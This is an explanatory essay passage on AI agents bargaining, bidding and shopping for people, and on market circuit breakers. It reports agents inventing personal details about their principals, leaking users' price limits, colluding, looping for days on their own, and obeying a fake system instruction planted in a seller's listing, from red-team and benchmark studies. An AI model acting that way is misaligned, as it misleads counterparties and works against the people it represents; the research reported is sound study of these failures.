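Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. Their experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if both cooperated. More transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs became more common over time.

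Whether this outcome is better depends on whom it affects. It would help two negotiators who might otherwise reach a stalemate. But the two owners in the example above have formed a cartel, and their customers pay $70 instead of $60. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as a model of collusion because they worry that AI systems meant to check each other might cooperate instead.

### Bidding agents and false values

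A principal can also change an agent's aims by entering a false number. Advertisers, for instance, often tell a bidding program what an advert is worth to them, and the program then bids in thousands of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, asked whether users of such programs should enter the true value.

Their agents minimise regret, which has a precise meaning here:

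regret = what the best single bid would have earned − what the agent actually earned

Suppose an agent has earned $30 in 100 auctions and would have earned $36 by bidding $2 every time. Its regret is $6, or 6 cents an auction. An agent is regret-minimising if its average regret per auction shrinks towards zero as the auctions continue. A common method, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and picks bids at random in proportion to their weights. Kolumbus and Nisan cite studies of large advertising auctions in which the bids were consistent with this kind of learning.

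In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves can't gain by bidding anything other than their true value, since their bid decides only whether they win. Kolumbus and Nisan found that this changes when two learning agents do the bidding. In one simulation, one user valued the item at $1 and the other at 50 cents. The first user's agent soon learned to bid above 50 cents every time. The other agent then lost whatever it bid, so its results didn't favor any one bid, and it kept bidding anywhere between zero and 50 cents. The winner therefore paid about 27 cents on average instead of 50.

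A user who values the item at 40 cents can exploit this by reporting a value of $1. If the rival honestly reports 50 cents, the agents behave as in the simulation, and the user always wins, pays about 27 cents and gains about 13 cents.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the high-value agent tries to bid as little as it can. Whenever its bid drops below the other user's value, the other agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. So the high-value agent ends up paying almost exactly the other user's value.

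| Report by a user whose true value is 40 cents | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents (true) | Loses, earns nothing | Loses, earns nothing |
| $1 (false) | Wins, pays about 27 cents, gains about 13 | Wins, pays about 50 cents, loses about 10 |

Understating the value doesn't help in the first-price auction either. The price depends on the rival's value, so a lower report can only make the user lose an auction they would have won at a profit. Users therefore do best by reporting honestly to their agents, even though people bidding for themselves in a first-price auction should bid below their true values. Users can gain by misreporting in the second-price auction, which was designed to make honest bidding safe.

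In the second-price example, the seller receives less, and the item goes to the user who values it less. Exaggerating is also risky. The price rises with the rival's report, so if both users exaggerate a lot, the winner can pay more than the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria. In each, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports a value low enough to lose, but there is no natural way to tell which user will do which.

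The seller can lose far more when several advertising slots are for sale. In a first-price auction for two slots, the seller received 31 percent of the total value when both users told the truth and 11 percent when they chose their reports strategically.

These results concern two bidders in long sequences of identical auctions. Losses should be smaller with many advertisers, though Kolumbus and Nisan think it is far from clear that the losses would be small. The results also depend on how the agents are designed. If all the agents begin with a long period of random bidding, they learn to bid their true values in second-price auctions, as standard theory predicts.

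### Learning in place of disclosure

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), a companion paper by the same two researchers, extends the analysis to other games, including quantity competition in which users report their production costs to their own agents. The arithmetic is the same as Fershtman and Judd's. With the figures used above, an owner who tells its agent that units cost $25 instead of $40 earns $450 if the rival is honest. When both owners choose their reports strategically, each reports $28 and earns $288.

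Here, however, the rival doesn't need to see the false report, because its agent learns from the larger output to produce less. With learning agents, the user no longer has to publish an agent's aims, which was the harder condition to meet. The user still has to leave the false report in place long enough for the other agent to adapt.

False reports can leave both users better off than honesty would, as they do in one of Kolumbus and Nisan's games. In games where the players' interests are opposed, such as matching pennies, a user can gain by misleading their agent if the other user is honest. If both choose their reports strategically, they get the same outcome as if both had been honest.

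In all these cases, according to Dube's *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), the most a user can gain from a false report is the difference between what the agent earns after an honest report and the most it would earn after any report. Honesty is therefore best only if no false report would lead the agent to earn more than it does when told the truth.

This depends on the agent as well as the auction. Some agents don't learn and just bid the value their user reports. In a second-price auction, bidding the true value is best, so the user should report it honestly. In a first-price auction, an honest user pays the item's full value when they win, and so gains nothing. If the item is worth $1 and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1, a user who reports 50 cents gains 25 cents on average. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite pattern with agents that learn.

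Safety limits can also reward false reports. Suppose the best bid is half the true value, but a cautious agent never bids more than 40 percent of the value its user reports. A user who overstates the value by a quarter raises the limit to the best bid. Dube imposed such a cap on language models from five providers. With every model, honest users missed out on some profit that they could have recovered by exaggerating.

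### Choosing an agent's preferences before it bargains

Schelling's buyer had to find a board that couldn't meet, but someone with an AI agent might only have to write a different instruction. Hadfield and Koh suggest studying this as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Earlier work on delegation suggests that people will often choose agents that are less eager for a deal than they are. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus, the total both sides stand to gain from a deal.

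In Schelling's house example, a sale creates $5,000 for the buyer and seller to share. Suppose each can choose either a moderate agent, which will accept as little as $1,000 of this, or a tough one, which will accept no less than $4,000.

| | Seller's agent is moderate | Seller's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is moderate | $2,500 each | Buyer $1,000, seller $4,000 |
| Buyer's agent is tough | Buyer $4,000, seller $1,000 | No sale |

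If both sides choose at the same time and neither has a special role, in equilibrium each picks a tough agent 60 percent of the time. The sale then fails in 36 percent of cases, and each side gets $1,600 on average instead of $2,500. Other equilibria have one tough side and one moderate side, and the sale always goes through. If the buyer has visibly committed to a tough agent, the seller does best with a moderate one. The damage therefore comes from both sides committing before they see the other's choice. Programs that read each other's code could avoid it, for example by being tough only towards agents that are tough themselves.

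Nobody appears to have tested the full game. Hadfield and Koh propose studying it but report no experiment. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, gives each agent a fixed objective and measures how well the agent pursues it, so principals don't choose aims. It cites a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which the outcomes of delegated bargaining still varied substantially between principals. People evidently pass on something of their own to their agents, but this doesn't show that they choose an agent's aims to influence the other side.

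The closest experiment concerns services such as car repairs, where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), human sellers could let Claude 3.5 Sonnet set their prices, diagnose the problem and choose the treatment. Some sellers could pick one of four objectives for the model, and some buyers could see the choice. According to the summary in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers who cared about their customers could out-compete selfish ones by delegating to the model when buyers could see its objective, but when buyers couldn't see it, they trusted the model less than a human seller.

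This supports the claim that visible aims change how others respond. But the experimenters didn't tell the sellers that buyers might see the objective, so the sellers had no reason to choose one for its effect on buyers. The buyers also had no agents of their own, so two stubborn agents could not meet and fail to reach a deal.

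## Language models that bargain and shop for people

The theory of tough delegates assumes that an agent will bargain the way its principal wants. Anyone can now tell a language model to haggle hard, and Anthropic has let its employees try this with their own belongings. The stakes were small, but the experiment is unusually good evidence because most other studies of bargaining agents use invented buyers and sellers.

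### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude models bought and sold things for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

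The agents bargained in ordinary language in a channel on Slack, the office's messaging system. A program gave them turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They couldn't consult the people they acted for, even to get a deal approved.

Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel, with the same employees and the same instructions. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants didn't know which it was until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Of those surveyed, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

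### What a stronger model was worth

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, or about 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two markets, for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

Neither effect is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.030 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers). But the agents chose which deals to make, so if Opus also found better opportunities, the estimates may overstate the difference in bargaining skill.

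The two effects nearly cancel out when both sides use Opus, so by these estimates two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. A better model therefore mostly moves money from one principal to the other. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three, so some of the extra deals may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

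The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. The survey also showed participants what they would have bought and sold in each market and asked them to rank the four results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. A split like this often happens by chance, so it is weak evidence either way. People may also have cared more about which things they got than about a difference of two or three dollars. Someone who sees only one result has even less chance of noticing that a better agent would have got more.

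### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what it sold for or what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could easily be chance.

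The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee, Rowan, asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent haggled over the folding bike in that character, describing itself tipping its hat and wiping away tears. Telling a model to be tough may change its tone more than the price it will accept. If so, a person who wants an agent to bargain harder would do better to give it a number, such as a minimum price.

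The evidence for this is limited because participants chose their own instructions and Claude later judged which were aggressive. With 69 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic notes some tension with the study by Imas and colleagues, in which people's prompting did affect how well their agents performed.

### A second snowboard and nineteen ping-pong balls

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent evidently had no information about what he owned and couldn't ask him. This was a small loss to the agent's own principal, of a kind that incomplete instructions make likely.

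In another purchase, an agent bought itself a gift because the employee it acted for, Mikaela, had told it to. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that they were a gift to itself. The offer was within the $5 limit stated in the agent's own message. The balls are now in Anthropic's office.

Agents also made up facts about their principals. Two of them spent a long time arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One apologised for replying slowly, saying life had been busy since it moved into a new place, and mentioned a chair that started conversations. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invented details did no harm, and the employee got the day with the dog. In the sale of a house or a used car, a made-up detail could mislead the other side and leave the principal responsible.

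The setting was also gentler than most markets. The participants were coworkers who had volunteered, half the items sold for $12 or less, and Anthropic supplied the money. All the agents were Claude models, and no company was trying to exploit them.

### Overspending, overpaying and stalling

Agents made more serious mistakes in simulated sales of expensive goods. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's and seller's agents both received the list price. The seller's agent also received an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent received its user's budget. The buyer's agent had instructions to get the lowest price it could, reject any deal over budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary.

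Each pair of agents bargained over every product with five different buyer budgets. For a laptop with a list price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. No sensible deal exists with the $560 budget, because it is below the wholesale cost, so at least one agent should refuse.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost | Ever paid more than the list price? |
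|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% | No |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% | No |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% | Yes |

Buyers' agents overspent only when the budget was below the list price, which is when a user can least afford it.

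Buyers' agents overpaid mostly when their budgets were generous. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent answered. The seller then asked for about that much, even if it was above the list price, and the buyer's agent accepted. Agents with large budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. A user might therefore do better by understating the budget to the agent, though too low a figure could lose the deal. The advertisers in the previous section gained in a similar way by misreporting to their bidding programs.

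Zhu and colleagues capped each negotiation at 30 rounds and counted it as a deadlock if neither side had agreed or walked away by then. Deadlocks were most common when weaker models were the buyers and had low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept bargaining after the seller had stated a final price. A deadlock is a small loss for both sides because it wastes computing time.

As in Project Deal, a weaker model cost its principal money. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as a baseline, then replaced the model on one side with a weaker one. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more, while weak sellers earned 7 to 14 percent less. The list price probably protected the buyers. Even the strong buyer got only about 6 percent off that price, so a weak one couldn't do much worse without paying more than the list price. In Project Deal, where the goods had no list price, weak buyers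 lost about as much as weak sellers.

### Newer models and money

Those nine models are now old, and the best models of late 2026 rarely make the simplest mistakes with money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets in a digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The three best models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) failed one task in 80 and never overspent or paid the wrong amount.

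Cheaper models still fell for simple tricks. Agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases when a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. The company that ran the test also operates the gateway it used to reach the models, and it ran each task only once per model. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for that to explain.

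These agents were paying quoted prices, so the test doesn't show how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and negotiate with suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so newer agents seem less likely to haggle forever. However, the models also abandoned 10.9 percent of the negotiations they opened during the year. No model got prices down to the supplier's lowest acceptable level. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 worst with 0.60. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style.

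They also still reveal too much. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), 17 models bargained for users in 1,435 scenarios each, some of which included pressure from an institution or attempts to extract private information. All but one of the models revealed the user's limit to the other side more often than they exceeded it. Depending on the model, agents revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations and exceeded it in 1 to 26 percent. An agent that tells the seller its user's limit is $1,000 will probably end up paying close to that, even if it never exceeds the limit.

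The best model represented its user faithfully in 75 percent of scenarios and the weakest in about 6 percent. A simple program with fixed rules did so in 92 percent. About half of all agreements failed this standard, so a high rate of completed deals is weak evidence that users got what they wanted.

### The first offer usually wins

An agent can also lose money by failing to compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by a team mostly from Microsoft, in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. One customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. An order that lacked even one of the required features was worth nothing to the customer.

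The agents usually accepted the first offer they received, at rates between 60 and 100 percent depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the smallest advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

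Accepting the first offer costs an agent's principal money if a later one is better. If one restaurant answers in a second and charges $14, while another takes five seconds and charges $11 for the same meal, an agent that accepts immediately overpays by $3. The slower restaurant also learns that a faster computer would bring in more customers than a lower price, so restaurants would compete on speed, as high-frequency traders do. The pricing programs described earlier would be even less likely to undercut each other, because the customers' agents wouldn't wait to see the lower price.

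More choice often made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them. The stronger models still did better than choosing at random among the restaurants that served the right dishes, and two of them came close to the best possible result when the search returned only the three best matches.

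*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) suggests that early offers still have a strong influence, although it measures something slightly different. Its agents traded in a simulated market where any agent could post an offer. The side that moved first opened with widely varying prices, while the other side's opening offers clustered around the first offer, even though that side had not yet committed to a price. With one smaller model, the pattern partly reversed. The first side sometimes offered the worst price it could accept, and the second side tried for a profit.

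### What shopping agents respond to

Many shopping agents will just choose from a page of listings, without bargaining. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each. They told three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose something a typical person would like.

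The models preferred lower prices and better ratings. They avoided products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those labelled "Overall Pick". Position on the page also mattered. According to the estimates for GPT-4.1, a product in the top left corner was almost nine times as likely to sell as an identical one in the bottom right. All three models favoured the top row, but different columns. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference, and the bias remained when the agent received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page.

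Different models can also have different preferences. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose from 3,600 sets of two or three real New York hotels. On the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The more expensive rooms were often better, so the $146 difference isn't simply a loss. But a user who just asks for a hotel hasn't chosen how to balance price and quality, and may not know that the model has. A model's preference doesn't follow from its maker or its ability. For one extra point on a ten-point review scale, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107, while the smallest model in the same family would pay $500.

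Kireyev found that more capable models chose more consistently. Five small or older models nearly always took the first hotel in the list, so a booking site could control their choice by reordering the list. The other 23 weighed the hotels' features.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed a language model two equally good products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the sentence was worth to the seller. These are the results for headphones.

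| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | 7.6% |

A seller who uses the second sentence can charge GPT-4o's user about $17 more for a pair of $130 headphones. Paying extra for a popular product can be reasonable, since popularity can be a sign of quality, but the agent could not check whether the claim was true. The agent's choice in the last row is harder to defend, because both sentences state the same fact. The models are not new, and the percentages shifted by several points when Buecheler and colleagues reworded the task, though the ranking of the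 sentences changed less.

### Sellers that write for software buyers

Once agents do the shopping, sellers have a reason to write product descriptions for them. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite one product's description. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model the buyer's agent used. The page showed eight products, so an equal share would be 12.5 percent, and a gain of 4 points from there would mean about a third more sales. Only a quarter of the rewrites produced a clear gain.

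The sales come from the other sellers, who can rewrite their descriptions too. If all eight do so equally well, each is back at 12.5 percent and has paid for the rewriting. The buyers' agents then have to choose among eight descriptions written to influence them. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study of sellers who planted text on their pages to make AI search assistants recommend their products. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every product less often.

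A seller also can't rely on the same text for long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top, and sales shifted between products although neither the shop nor the goods had changed.

Because some sellers will lie, Bansal and colleagues added false claims to some businesses' descriptions, such as fake Michelin recognition, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, hiding commands in text in the hope that a model will obey them. One description included a fake system instruction that customers' agents must always choose that restaurant.

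Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the most aggressive prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection often redirected all the payments to the dishonest business, and ordinary exaggeration also worked. Although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to deceive, it was also one of the models that sometimes accepted every first offer.

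### A shared taste for model-written text

A seller may not need any special technique, because models tend to prefer text written by a model. Laurito and colleagues showed this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human version and a model's version of each item, seeing each pair in both orders.

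The models chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over human-written ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. Both descriptions were of the same product, so product differences can't explain the choices. A small business whose owner writes the listings could therefore lose sales to a competitor that sells identical products but uses a chatbot to describe them. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

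Models don't seem to favour their own writing over that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results and found that models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than the overall pattern would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. A seller therefore doesn't have to guess which company's model a customer uses, since the same machine-written description works on all of them.

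Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts determined a large share of the choices. Llama 3.1 70B, an extreme case, chose the first text 92 percent of the time. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this bias can't have created the preference for machine-written text, but it could have hidden part of it.

### Nine days of messages

Agents can also waste their owners' money by replying to each other, even when they aren't buying anything. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) connected language models to email, files and the chat service Discord for two weeks and invited twenty researchers to make them fail. One researcher told Ash and Flux, two agents that belonged to other people, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question.

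Ash and Flux did so for at least nine days, until an owner stepped in. Without being asked, they also designed a procedure for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a background task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Both agents were following an instruction, and the researchers were deliberately trying to cause a loop. Two of their earlier attempts had failed. In one, Ash checked for changed files for a few minutes and then stopped. In the other, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but realized its mistake after about six minutes.

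The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. The owner of two agents saw them answering each other, panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that companies count when charging for language models. At $3 per million tokens, that is 18 cents, though the bill would be higher if the count leaves out the earlier messages that a model has to process again before each reply. The cost was trivial, but the person who started the exchange didn't pay it. Shapira and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same method to run up someone else's bill.

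The loop gain was one because each message produced one reply, so the conversation neither grew nor died out. If three agents were each instructed to answer every message from the others, each message would produce two replies, and the tenth round alone would contain 1,024 messages.

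## Trading halts, price limits and other rules for markets run by programs

The messages between Ash and Flux stopped when an owner stepped in. Nobody owns all the agents in a market, so exchanges and regulators rely on rules that apply automatically. The best known is the circuit breaker, which halts trading.

### Time for buyers to arrive

A halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling, and gives buyers time to arrive before sellers use up the existing buy orders. *Can Circuit Breakers Calm a Market Panic?* (Barhat, 2020) describes a halt as a forced pause in which investors can reassess and take in new information. A halt also interrupts programs that react to each new price, as the five-second pause did in 2010. Halts are mainly a remedy for shared loss, since ten funds that all have to sell will get better prices if there are more buyers.

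US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Brady Commission recommended them. The current rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect on all US share trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Stops for the rest of the day |

The first two thresholds apply only before 3:25 pm, and each can stop trading only once a day. Trading in each share restarts with an auction.

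The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how difficult it has been to choose the thresholds. The first halt came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had fallen 350 points. That was only 4.54 percent, and the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent, which proved too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash of 2010. Even a 10 percent fall wouldn't have stopped trading that afternoon, because the first threshold didn't apply after 2:30 pm. The present thresholds date from 2012.

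### The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 has reached the 7 percent threshold on four days, all at the start of the Covid pandemic.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after the halt on all four days. That doesn't mean the halts failed, because the pandemic was real news and a pause can't change what companies are worth. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Quoted prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending.

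This is reasonable evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that it calmed anyone. Nobody knows how the same mornings would have gone without a halt, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had held their opening auctions, so it mainly postponed the start of trading. The group was also partly judging its own rules, because it consisted of exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, with advisers from large trading firms.

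### Limits on single shares

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges also introduced price limits for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share generally stops for five minutes. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band is 5 percent either way for the largest companies' shares and 10 percent for most others, with wider bands for shares that cost $3 or less. A large company's share that has averaged $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

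These bands address the losses an agent causes the person it acts for. With a 5 percent band in 2010, an investor's stop-loss order couldn't have sold Accenture shares for a cent each when they had just been trading at about $40, because the lowest permitted price would have been about $38.

On 24 August 2015, however, the bands and other safeguards seem to have added to the confusion. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the market opened, SPY had fallen more than 5 percent and E-mini futures had reached their 5 percent limit. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds didn't start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without prices for those shares, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and some funds' prices plunged.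 Trading was paused 1,278 times that day, including 1,058 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each.

Missing share prices probably explain only part of this. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no trading pauses. Still, the episode resembles the afternoon of 19 October 1987, when arbitrageurs stopped trading because they lacked reliable prices. A pause in one share protects the people trading it but removes a price that other people's programs need.

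### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China's stock market fell by almost half in the summer of 2015, and the regulator responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5 percent, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7 percent, the market would close for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 pm, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The market closed for the day at 1:33 pm. On Thursday the index reached the first threshold at 9:42 am, 12 minutes after the opening, and DW reports that it reached the second after one minute of renewed trading. The 29 minutes in the title of Cendrowski (2016), *China’s Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes*, include the halt, so people had been able to trade for less than a quarter of an hour. According to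 Li (2016), in *Stock plunge triggers another trading halt*, the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night, saying it had "more negative effects than positive".

*Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, gives other reasons for the fall. A six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and a survey of manufacturers had been weak, though not surprisingly so. But the thresholds were also badly chosen for such a volatile market. By one count, the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer.

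### The magnet effect

Many people blamed the circuit breaker itself. In a 1994 model, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had shown how traders who foresee a halt might cause it, an effect now called the magnet effect. People who need to sell would normally spread their sales over the day. If the index nears a threshold, they sell at once because they fear being unable to sell later, and their sales push the index past it.

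Suppose selling immediately instead of gradually costs an investor 1 percent of the shares' value, and being unable to sell overnight costs 5 percent. Selling immediately is then the better choice if the chance of a closure is above 20 percent. If the market would stop for only 15 minutes, being unable to sell might cost 1.25 percent, and the chance would have to be above 80 percent. Each early sale also makes a closure more likely. As prices approach the level that triggers a closure, a given fall therefore leads to more selling than usual, which raises the loop gain at the point where the rule was supposed to lower it.

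Most studies of the Chinese episode find some magnet effect.

- Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, used more than 30 million observations of trading in individual shares. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a threshold, even after they allowed for ordinary momentum. The effect was stronger at 7 percent than at 5 percent, as the example above would predict.
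- Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied index futures second by second. Near a threshold, prices weren't more likely to fall and ordinary volatility didn't rise, but sudden jumps became more likely. Traders demanded more liquidity and nobody supplied more. A control period without the rule, in which the index also moved far enough to have set it off, showed no such pattern.

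The 30 million observations are weaker evidence than they sound, because they come from two thresholds on each of two days. If something else frightened investors that week, it would have affected all the observations.

Most of the American evidence is against a magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The Working Group also saw no magnet effect, noting that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and that on the four halt days it settled at levels unrelated to any threshold. But three of those halts followed large overnight falls and came almost as soon as the market opened, so traders had little time to sell ahead of them. Prices slid towards the threshold over a couple of hours only on 18 March, so the American record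 offers at most one good test of the effect.

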